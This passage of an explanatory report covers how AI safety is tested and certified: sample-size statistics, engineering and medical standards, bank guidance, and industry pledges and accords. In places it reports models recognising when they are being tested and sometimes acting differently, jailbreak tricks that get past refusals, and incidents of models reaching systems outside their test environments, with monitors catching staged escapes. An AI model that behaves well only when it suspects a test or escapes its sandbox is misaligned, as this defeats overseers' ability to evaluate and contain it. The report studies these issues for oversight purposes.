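The figure of 3,000 comes from a short calculation. If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the chance of such a clean run must be no more than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur gives the exact numbers:

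| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, compared these numbers with eight widely used sets of safety tests, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520, so a run with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 174. A model that failed once in 1,000 requests would still get through all 520 without a failure 59% of the time. Such tests can provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones. Rare failures add up when a service is heavily used. One that answers a million questions a day and fails once in 100,000 makes ten errors daily.

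A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good products. A dosing chatbot that failed once in 2,000 questions, half the maximum acceptable rate, would pass the 3,000-question test only 22% of the time. If the laboratory asked 20,000 questions, almost seven times as many, and allowed up to 12 failures, the same chatbot would pass 79% of the time. One that failed once in 1,000 would pass only 4% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which proposes drawing random tests from a model of a system's working conditions, recommends planning for both the risk of rejecting a good system and the risk of accepting a bad one.

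A common standard would also have to limit retests. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 questions has a 5% chance of passing the original test by luck. If its developer could run the test ten times and report only the best result, that chance would be 40%.

Long tasks are even more demanding. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without error only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). To complete 99% of such tasks, it could fail only about once in 5,000 steps, and showing this would take about 15,000 single-step tests without a failure. These figures assume that any mistake ruins the task. If the agent noticed and corrected half of its mistakes, it would complete about 78% of the tasks.

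### When tests are not independent

These calculations work only if each test is an independent sample of the conditions in which the system will be used. In a test of a car's sensors, 3,000 consecutive video frames may show the same truck on the same wet road, so they can't be counted as 3,000 independent tests. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of laser sensors for cars, therefore has testers define what counts as one independent unit, which may be a whole recording.

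Chatbot testers create the same problem when they write many prompts from one template. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts provide only as much evidence as about 880 independent ones. If none of them produced a failure, the test would show a failure rate below roughly 1 in 290, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent prompts would show.

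Safeguards can fail together, just as two tests can miss the same dangerous models. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, allows for the possibility that two filters together stop no more than the better one would alone, unless there is evidence that their errors are independent.

The assumption fails completely for attackers, because they search for the inputs that work. Testing a model on thousands of random questions reveals little about what a skilled attacker could find in a week. Kaur counts a whole attack campaign as one test, since an expert chooses each attempt based on the last. A single campaign can still be informative if the team has practised on models already known to be safe or unsafe. If the team breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time, then a failure to break a new model is nine times as likely when the model is safe as when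 it is unsafe. These rates are illustrative, and Kaur notes that AI companies almost never report the real ones.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much repeated tries matter. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved the original. They also selected questions that at least one of a group of AI models had got wrong.

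Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. A stricter measure was the calculated chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 right answers out of 16. On that measure the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The stricter measure also widened gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries, but by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

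The results also show that failures cluster. If each answer had failed independently, the top five models' single-try scores would imply an average of only about 60% on the stricter measure. They did better because many of their errors were repeated failures on the same questions. Different models also often failed the same questions. For example, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant in one family, so a second model may be a poorer backup than its own score suggests.

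The researchers chose questions that models had failed, so the 86% doesn't estimate reliability in everyday use. They also didn't hold people to the same standard. Individuals answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but each tried only once. About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, so a dosing chatbot that handles only text might do better. A reliability clause therefore has to state its conditions, because "correct 97% of the time" could describe a model that always fails on a few kinds of image or one that occasionally fails on any kind.

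### Why measurement is the weak point

Even a well-designed test loses value over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found 29 highly saturated, meaning the leading models' scores were too close to tell apart reliably. Older and smaller benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions private did not seem to help, though only four of the benchmarks were private.

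Saturation matters less for a standard with a pass mark than for a ranking. If every dosing chatbot passes because all of them have become safe, the test is still working as intended. But they may also pass because developers trained them, deliberately or not, on similar questions, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which happened. Tests can also contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a popular customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

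Models also change after testing. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits, distinguishes between replacing the model behind a name and keeping the model but changing its filters, default settings or infrastructure. Either can make an audit out of date. The paper cites research that found large changes in how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled mathematics and code between March and June 2023, and other research that found GPT-3.5's decision biases largely stable between versions. An auditor therefore has to test again to know how much a model's behaviour has changed. The sixth part of the dosing clause ends the certificate at every change, but a developer that updates its filters weekly would then need 3,000 new questions each week. A more practical standard might require a short test after small changes and the full test after large ones. It would have to define "large", and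 Abraham and Bucknall suggest basing the definition on new capabilities, measured changes in behaviour and which component the developer altered.

The hardest problem may be that models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or behave differently as a result.

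Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the other hazardous tasks. But suspicion did not seem to influence outcomes systematically. In one case, a model reasoned that the correct response to a test might be to refuse, then carried out the instruction anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's awareness of a test changed its behaviour, and another experiment that found small effects at most.

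The mere possibility that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test can undermine a certificate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Adding questions would not solve this, since a model that behaves well only in tests would pass 300,000 questions as easily as 3,000. Drawing questions from real use should make a test harder to recognise, and Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside its results.

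### Certifying the process instead

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) argues that there is no settled science for assessing the most advanced models. It proposes certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, so that a certificate does not depend on a single result. It also recommends that the certifying body state plainly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

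A certificate for how a company tests and approves changes need not expire with every update. It can also cover failures too rare for any practical amount of testing to rule out, and work that has no pass mark, such as searching for new hazards.

Certifying a company's process does not prove that its product is safe. Two companies could follow identical procedures and keep perfect records, yet one could sell a dosing chatbot that fails once in 100 questions and the other a chatbot that fails once in 10,000. Both would get the same certificate, so it would not help a hospital choose between them. ISO/IEC 42001 already has this limitation because it does not set a score that the model must reach. Companies may also put their effort into paperwork, which is easier to improve than a failure rate.

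Monitoring partly answers the objection, because it produces results. A chatbot that handles 100,000 questions a day handles 300,000 in three days, enough in principle to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 if no failures are found. But someone has to recognise the failures, and if monitors catch only half of them, a clean record over those three days shows only that the rate is below 1 in 50,000. Monitoring also finds a failure only after it has reached a patient or customer. That may be acceptable when a chatbot gives a wrong refund, but not when it helps someone make a biological weapon.

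Boiler certification combines the two approaches. ASME certifies a manufacturer's quality system, and an inspector then checks the boilers themselves. An AI standard could do the same for failures that are common enough to measure. It could require the dosing chatbot's maker to have a certified process, pass a test for each major version, and monitor the chatbot between tests. For rare catastrophes, neither a clean test nor a good process is strong evidence of safety. A standard would have to rely more on checking whether the model has the dangerous capability at all, on test attacks by teams with a known success rate, and on limiting who can use the model while its safety is uncertain.

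## Can one standard serve hospitals, cars, banks and chatbots?

A hospital, a car maker and a bank may all build on the same AI model, and all three need to know which version they are running. A *horizontal standard*, which applies to every sector, can cover this shared need. A test of drug doses is useless to a car maker, so it belongs in a *sector standard*, which applies to only one sector.

Horizontal standards suit whatever the sectors have in common, such as vocabulary, record-keeping and protecting a model from theft. They are also the only kind that covers a general chatbot, which belongs to no regulated sector. ISO/IEC 42001 is horizontal, as are the US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and most of the standards that European bodies are writing for the EU's AI Act. Sector standards are better at setting pass marks, because the people who write them know what the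 product is for and what harm it can do. Many are also backed by a regulator.

### How engineers put a number on safety

IEC 61508, an international standard from the late 1990s, covers electronic systems that keep machinery safe, such as one that shuts a valve when the pressure in a chemical tank rises too high. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on dangerous failures. The limit depends on whether the system works continuously or acts only when something goes wrong.

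| Level | Continuous system: dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent in years of running | On-demand system: failures when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 11 | Fewer than 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 1 million | 114 | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million | 1,142 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million | 11,416 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

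Suppose a tank would burst once every 10 years without a shutdown system, and its owner may tolerate at most one burst every 5,000 years. The system can then fail no more than once in 500 times it is needed, which calls for SIL 2.

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, adapts this approach to road vehicles. A car maker rates each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could keep control. Steering that locks at speed gets the worst rating on all three and therefore the top level, D. Lowering any one rating by a step lowers the level by a letter, down to A, below which ordinary quality control is enough. At level D, the target for random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours.

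These rates apply to hardware, which wears out or breaks at random. Software doesn't wear out, and a bug causes the same mistake whenever the same conditions recur, so neither standard gives software its own failure rate. Both require engineers to use stricter methods of specifying, writing and checking software at each higher level.

### Why learned models fit badly

Those methods start from a specification of what the software must do. Engineers divide it into smaller requirements and link each one to a piece of code and a test. Nobody can write such a specification for recognising a pedestrian, so developers train a model on examples instead. What the model learns is spread over millions or billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement such as "detect people carrying umbrellas".

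Some of the usual software checks also reveal little about neural networks. For the most critical software in a car, ISO 26262 recommends measuring whether the tests have exercised every condition in the code. A neural network performs largely the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so a single picture can exercise nearly all of its code. A high coverage score is therefore almost no evidence that the network can recognize pedestrians.

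Learned models can also cause harm when nothing has broken. A camera and its software may work as designed and still mistake a white lorry for the sky. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so car makers needed a second standard, ISO 21448, for functions that are inadequate even when they work as intended.

Testing alone cannot demonstrate failure rates this low. By the rule of three, showing fewer than one failure in 100 million hours takes about 300 million hours of testing without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 34 years, and the testing might have to start again if the model were retrained.

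The car industry has tried to adapt with ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, which covers AI in the safety-related systems of road vehicles. Under it, engineers must specify, check and maintain training data much as they do code, and the developer must then argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The document sets no maximum error rate for a pedestrian detector, so two companies could follow it and accept different rates. It is also provisional, and ISO's rules require it to be converted or withdrawn within six years.

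### Medical devices: changes agreed in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps diagnose or treat patients. A maker normally needs a new review before it changes a device significantly, which is awkward for AI that developers retrain often. The FDA therefore lets makers agree on a change plan with it in advance, as set out in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them and what risks they bring. The maker can then make each covered change without a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

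For example, the maker of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it twice a year on scans from new hospitals. It could promise to release a new version only if that version still finds at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans. The maker could then retrain the program without a new application, but would need one to teach it to look for tumours.

This system is in operation, but FDA has little experience applying it to generative AI, which produces text or images. By September 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. In August it published a discussion paper on the subject. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that introduces the paper, describes it as neither guidance nor a proposal to change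 policy.

The paper borrows from the way doctors qualify. A device would first take a set of benchmark tests, much like an exam. Its maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device in a clinic without letting anyone act on its answers. FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has raised this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Lenz also points to a more basic omission, which is that pass marks are supposed to come from a device's design requirements, yet the paper does not discuss how to write those for a device whose answers vary. Car engineers have the same difficulty writing requirements that involve pedestrians.

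Reuter reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) that hundreds of comments came in. Vaidya reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to answer for the safety of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

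Some generative tools reach patients without the usual review. A pilot programme lets participants sell their products without prior authorisation while they collect data, and one participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice. The glucose-sensor company Dexcom added a generative feature that gives wellness advice, and said the feature needed no application. General chatbots are outside the FDA's remit, though MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models said they used them for mental health.

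### Banks: guidance that leaves out generative AI

US bank supervisors have had guidance on the risks of models since 2011, and they replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. It recommends that independent experts challenge the model and that the bank validate it, usually before first use, and keep comparing its estimates with what happens. If a model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default and 5% do, the bank knows that something is wrong.

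The guidance excludes generative AI and agents in a footnote that describes them as "novel and rapidly evolving". This makes some sense because a written summary of a loan application makes no prediction that the bank can check a year later. But a bank that buys such a tool still has to decide how to test it, and the footnote leaves that to the bank's own governance. The guidance is a weak standard even for older kinds of model. It mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI.

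In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that applies mainly to generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. The framework suggests classifying a system by what happens if it fails, not by how advanced it is, so a simple program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal memos. It creates no requirements or expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) makes clear. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also have new questions and risk tiers that their examiners may use, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

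Older laws still apply to AI. FINOS, an open-source group in the finance industry, points out that a generative loan tool remains subject to fair-lending law and the rules on notifying rejected applicants. But in April banks lost their single framework for defending such a tool to their supervisors.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

An organisation certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has convinced an outside auditor that it has an orderly system for managing its AI. It has decided which of its activities the system covers, made named people responsible for it, and assessed the AI's risks and likely effects on individuals and society. It has also compared its safeguards with the standard's list of 38 controls and justified any it left out. It must then carry out internal audits and management reviews to check that the system keeps working.

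Certification has some value for buyers. A hospital choosing between two suppliers can expect the certified one to have a procedure for complaints and somebody who must act on them. But the buyer should check the certificate's scope first, because a company can certify one service and leave out another.

The certificate covers the company, and the rules for certifiers forbid the company from using the mark in any way that suggests its product was certified. The company chooses its own tests and pass marks, whether its product sorts holiday photographs or prioritises emergency patients.

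### One model in three products

Suppose three American companies build the same general-purpose model into their products. The first product is a triage assistant, sold to hospitals, that reads a nurse's notes and suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor. The second summarises loan applications for a bank's staff, who make the decisions. The third is a car's voice assistant, which plays music and answers questions but cannot steer or brake.

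| | Triage assistant | Loan-review tool | Car voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What applies | Medical device law | Lending law; the bank guidance excludes the tool | ISO 26262, which US law does not require |
| Who tests what | The device maker tests the finished device for its stated use, and FDA reviews the evidence | The bank chooses its own tests and checks that its lending is lawful | The car maker checks that the assistant cannot interfere with the brakes or steering |
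| What nobody has to test | Whether advice worsens after a change that the device maker did not make | Whether a summary omits a fact that would have changed the decision | Whether the assistant gives dangerous advice about a warning light |

The triage assistant faces the strictest rules, at least while its maker presents it as a medical device. If the maker sold it as an administrative tool that sorts a clinic's messages, it might avoid FDA review, and then nobody would have to check whether it ranked a message about chest pain too low. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive describes most generative tools now on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

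Lending law would apply if the loan tool's errors led the bank to treat one group worse than another, but probably not if the tool overlooked a second income in 2% of applications from every group. The bank could honestly tell each rejected applicant that the reason was "insufficient income" without anyone noticing that the income figure was wrong.

A driver who sees a red oil-pressure light may ask the car's voice assistant whether it is safe to continue, and the assistant may wrongly say yes. Yet the car maker would probably conclude that the assistant needs only ordinary quality control, because it controls nothing dangerous. ISO/PAS 8800 would then not apply.

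The maker of the model may test whether the model helps people build weapons or attack computers. California's law on large developers concerns catastrophes, and one wrongly sorted patient is far below its threshold. All four companies could hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates even if none had tested for the three failures in the last row of the table.

### What happens when the model changes

Suppose the model's maker releases an update that gives shorter answers and refuses fewer harmless questions. Most users prefer it, and it scores slightly better on the maker's own tests. But in the triage assistant, it asks one follow-up question about chest pain instead of the three the old version asked. It leaves second incomes out of some loan summaries. In the car, it answers the question about the oil light instead of telling the driver to stop and read the manual.

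The triage company may not know that anything has changed. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that device makers see little of the models they buy, although those models can determine what a device refuses to answer and how it presents its output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA has asked how makers should detect such changes, and mentions change plans as one possible mechanism. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists contracts and technical controls as others.

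A change plan works well when the device maker decides what to change, but it is harder to write one for a change that another company will design next year. The triage company could promise to rerun 2,000 stored cases before adopting any new version, and to reject a version that underrated a larger number of urgent patients than the last one did. That works only if the model's maker keeps the old version available in the meantime. If the old version will be withdrawn in six months and the new one needs a fresh FDA review, which the agency aims to finish in about 90 days, the company has roughly three months to find the problem, fix it and apply.

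The bank has fewer obligations. The OCC's examiners may consider whether it reassessed the tool after a material change, but the bank decides which changes are material, and it too must first know that the tool has changed. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* lists a critical supplier changing its model among the things banks and regulators still need to understand. The car maker might learn of the update from customers if the model runs in a data centre and nothing in the car has changed.

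The hospital would see some delayed patients, the bank some disputed refusals and the car maker a few ruined engines. None would have much reason to suspect a common cause. Only the model's maker could connect any complaints, and nobody is required to send it the reports.

### Three ways to divide the work

A single standard for all sectors would reach the model's maker and cover general chatbots, which no sector regulator covers. One audit could also replace several. But no single error limit suits every use. An assistant that misunderstands one request in 100 is reliable enough to choose music but far too unreliable to sort emergency patients. A standard for both must either set a limit that is wrong for one of them or let the company choose the limit, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

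Separate sector standards avoid this, and they use regulators who already know how patients and borrowers come to harm. They suit single-purpose products, such as the program that looks for strokes. But each sector's regulator sees only its own products and has little power over the company that made the model. Separate standards also duplicate testing. If 200 products use one model that changes every month, retesting each product after every change takes 2,400 rounds of testing a year, much of it on the same basic abilities.

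The remaining option is a common core with additions for each sector. Engineers already work this way with IEC 61508, a core standard from which committees derived standards for cars, railways, chemical plants and nuclear power. An AI core could require the model's maker to announce changes in advance, keep old versions running for a fixed period, share its test results and accept reports of failures from the companies that use the model. The sector standards would set the tests and pass marks for triage, lending or driving.

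Critics can fairly reply that good results on the core would create false confidence. A model might read 99% of documents correctly in the shared test but only 90% of hurried notes from a night shift. The FDA seems aware of this risk. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), its discussion paper raises the idea of a confidential file in which a model's maker could describe its model. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to prove their own products safe. The critics' objection is a good reason to keep verdicts on safety out of the core. It is a weaker argument against duties to give notice and keep records, which would have helped all three companies in the example and which none of them could easily secure alone.

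FDA's proposed file would be voluntary, and a model maker that earns little from hospitals has little reason to submit one, so somebody would need the power to make the core compulsory. Sector additions take time. The car industry's version of IEC 61508 appeared about 13 years after the first parts of the original, and generative AI has spread to hospitals, banks and cars much faster than that.

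## What have AI companies built on their own?

Since 2023, the largest AI companies have set up a trade body that exchanges safety information, helped build a benchmark that grades chatbots, adopted several common protocols and signed public pledges. In September 2026, six of them signed another at the White House, and three of those six are planning their own standards body.

### The Frontier Model Forum

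In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by its members. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only companies that develop frontier models can join, which excludes universities, customers and campaign groups. xAI, Nvidia, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not join.

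The Forum has published technical reports on testing for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors. The reports describe what members do and where members agree. They don't set a test score at which a member must hold back a model, and the Forum cannot fine a member that ignores them.

The Frontier Model Forum's most practical achievement may be an information-sharing agreement, which all six members had signed by March 2025. It covers flaws in models and their safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, a company that finds a phrase that makes its model ignore its safety training can warn the other five before attackers try the phrase on their models. Members have a reason to share because a warning takes little effort to send and each may need one later. Outsiders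 cannot see how often members send warnings, so they cannot easily judge how much harm the agreement prevents.

### A grade for chatbots

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, released a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. It tests a chatbot with about 12,000 hidden prompts in twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and defamation. A group of AI models checks whether each answer violates MLCommons' written rules. Developers can practise on another 12,000 public prompts.

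The grade depends mainly on how often the chatbot's answers violate the rules compared with those of a reference system, which MLCommons based on small open-weight models available in late 2024. The last column below assumes that 2% of the reference system's answers violate the rules.

| Grade | Share of violating answers | Violating answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Fewer than 12 |
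| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 12 to 119 |
| Good | Half to 1.5 times the reference rate | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | More than 720 |

No chatbot earned Excellent at the launch. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku got Very Good and OpenAI's GPT-4o got Good.

MLCommons grades a chatbot on each category as well as overall, because a good overall grade can hide a serious weakness. Suppose each category has 1,000 prompts, and a chatbot gives 70 violating answers about self-harm and none about anything else. Its overall rate of violating answers is about 0.6%, which is graded Very Good. Its rate on self-harm is 7%, which is graded Poor because it is more than three times the reference rate.

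MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark uses single prompts from ordinary users, not determined attackers. In October 2025 MLCommons published a trial version of a test that adds common tricks for getting past refusals, and the average text model's safety score fell by about 20 percentage points. AILuminate gives companies a common measure of safety, but MLCommons does not set a minimum grade for release, so each company decides what is safe enough.

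### Why interfaces come first

Companies have agreed much faster on how to connect their products. Before the Model Context Protocol, a developer usually had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application and an outside tool. Ten applications and 100 tools could need 1,000 connectors. With a common protocol, they need only 110, one for each application and each tool. Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. That December, Anthropic gave it to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new foundation operates under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Google had given its Agent-to-Agent Protocol to the Linux Foundation six months earlier.

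A company that adopts such a protocol benefits immediately. It doesn't have to trust its rivals, because a product that breaks the protocol visibly fails to connect. A limit on dangerous models is more like the two-lab example, because a rival can gain by secretly breaking it.

Both kinds of rule appear in the protocol's specification. The 2025 versions define exactly how an application requests an action from a tool, and an application that gets this wrong won't work. They also recommend that a person be able to refuse each action, but the protocol cannot enforce this, so an application without this safeguard still connects.

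The comparison is a little unfair to safety standards, because Anthropic offered a finished product that others could adopt or ignore, so nobody had to negotiate the first version. A company could publish a safety test the same way, but its rivals would have less reason to adopt it.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Seven AI companies made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-generated content, report their models' limits, and research both AI's risks to society and its uses for major social problems. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

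*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the public disclosures of all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have sound reasons not to describe its security. The low score is therefore weak evidence that model weights are easy to steal, but stronger evidence that the public cannot tell whether companies kept the promise. The researchers recommend that future pledges require disclosures that outsiders can verify. The study cannot show how much the pledge changed companies' behavior, because some would have tested their models anyway.

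At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release any model whose risk they couldn't keep below that level.

The promise to publish frameworks had a visible effect. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had them before the summit, and by late 2025 Stelling and colleagues could compare twelve. But Mistral and Z.ai also signed, and the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from either by June 2026. The harder promise, to pause, has fared worse. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all signed in Seoul and have since weakened or voided pledges to pause. The Seoul text set no penalty for breaking either promise.

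### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Stan also cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted the text. The dinner took place a week before the signing, according to Gold (2026) in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*.

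Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

- **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
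- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- **An external auditor or evaluator** independently assesses whether the controls work.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Suppose a company has a monitor that should detect a model trying to leave its test environment. The internal team stages ten escapes to test it, and the auditor repeats the exercise. The board committee learns that the monitor caught seven and asks what the company will do about the other three. These checks are useful and include the internal audits and board committees that Stelling and colleagues found AI companies had neglected, but the four layers don't determine whether catching seven of ten is good enough.

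The example is realistic. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their tests. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

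Experts interviewed by Rugaber and colleagues disagreed about its value. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including on safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing when incidents will do more harm as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

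The government set up a task force to oversee the accord, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. The task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed the accord's first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

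| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

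These dates make the accord easier to check than the pledges of 2023. On 1 January, anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But Stan points out that the commitments are still voluntary and that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The sequence is also awkward, because companies will hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply.

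The accord's effect depends on how the six companies interpret "minimum internal standards", a phrase from the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If they write one common minimum, it will be close to a management-system standard. If each company writes its own, the six auditors will check different things, and buyers will be no better able to compare the results.

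### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a more ambitious plan to create an AI standards body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the funding, since the body would need expensive specialists and computing power. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called in September for the industry to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

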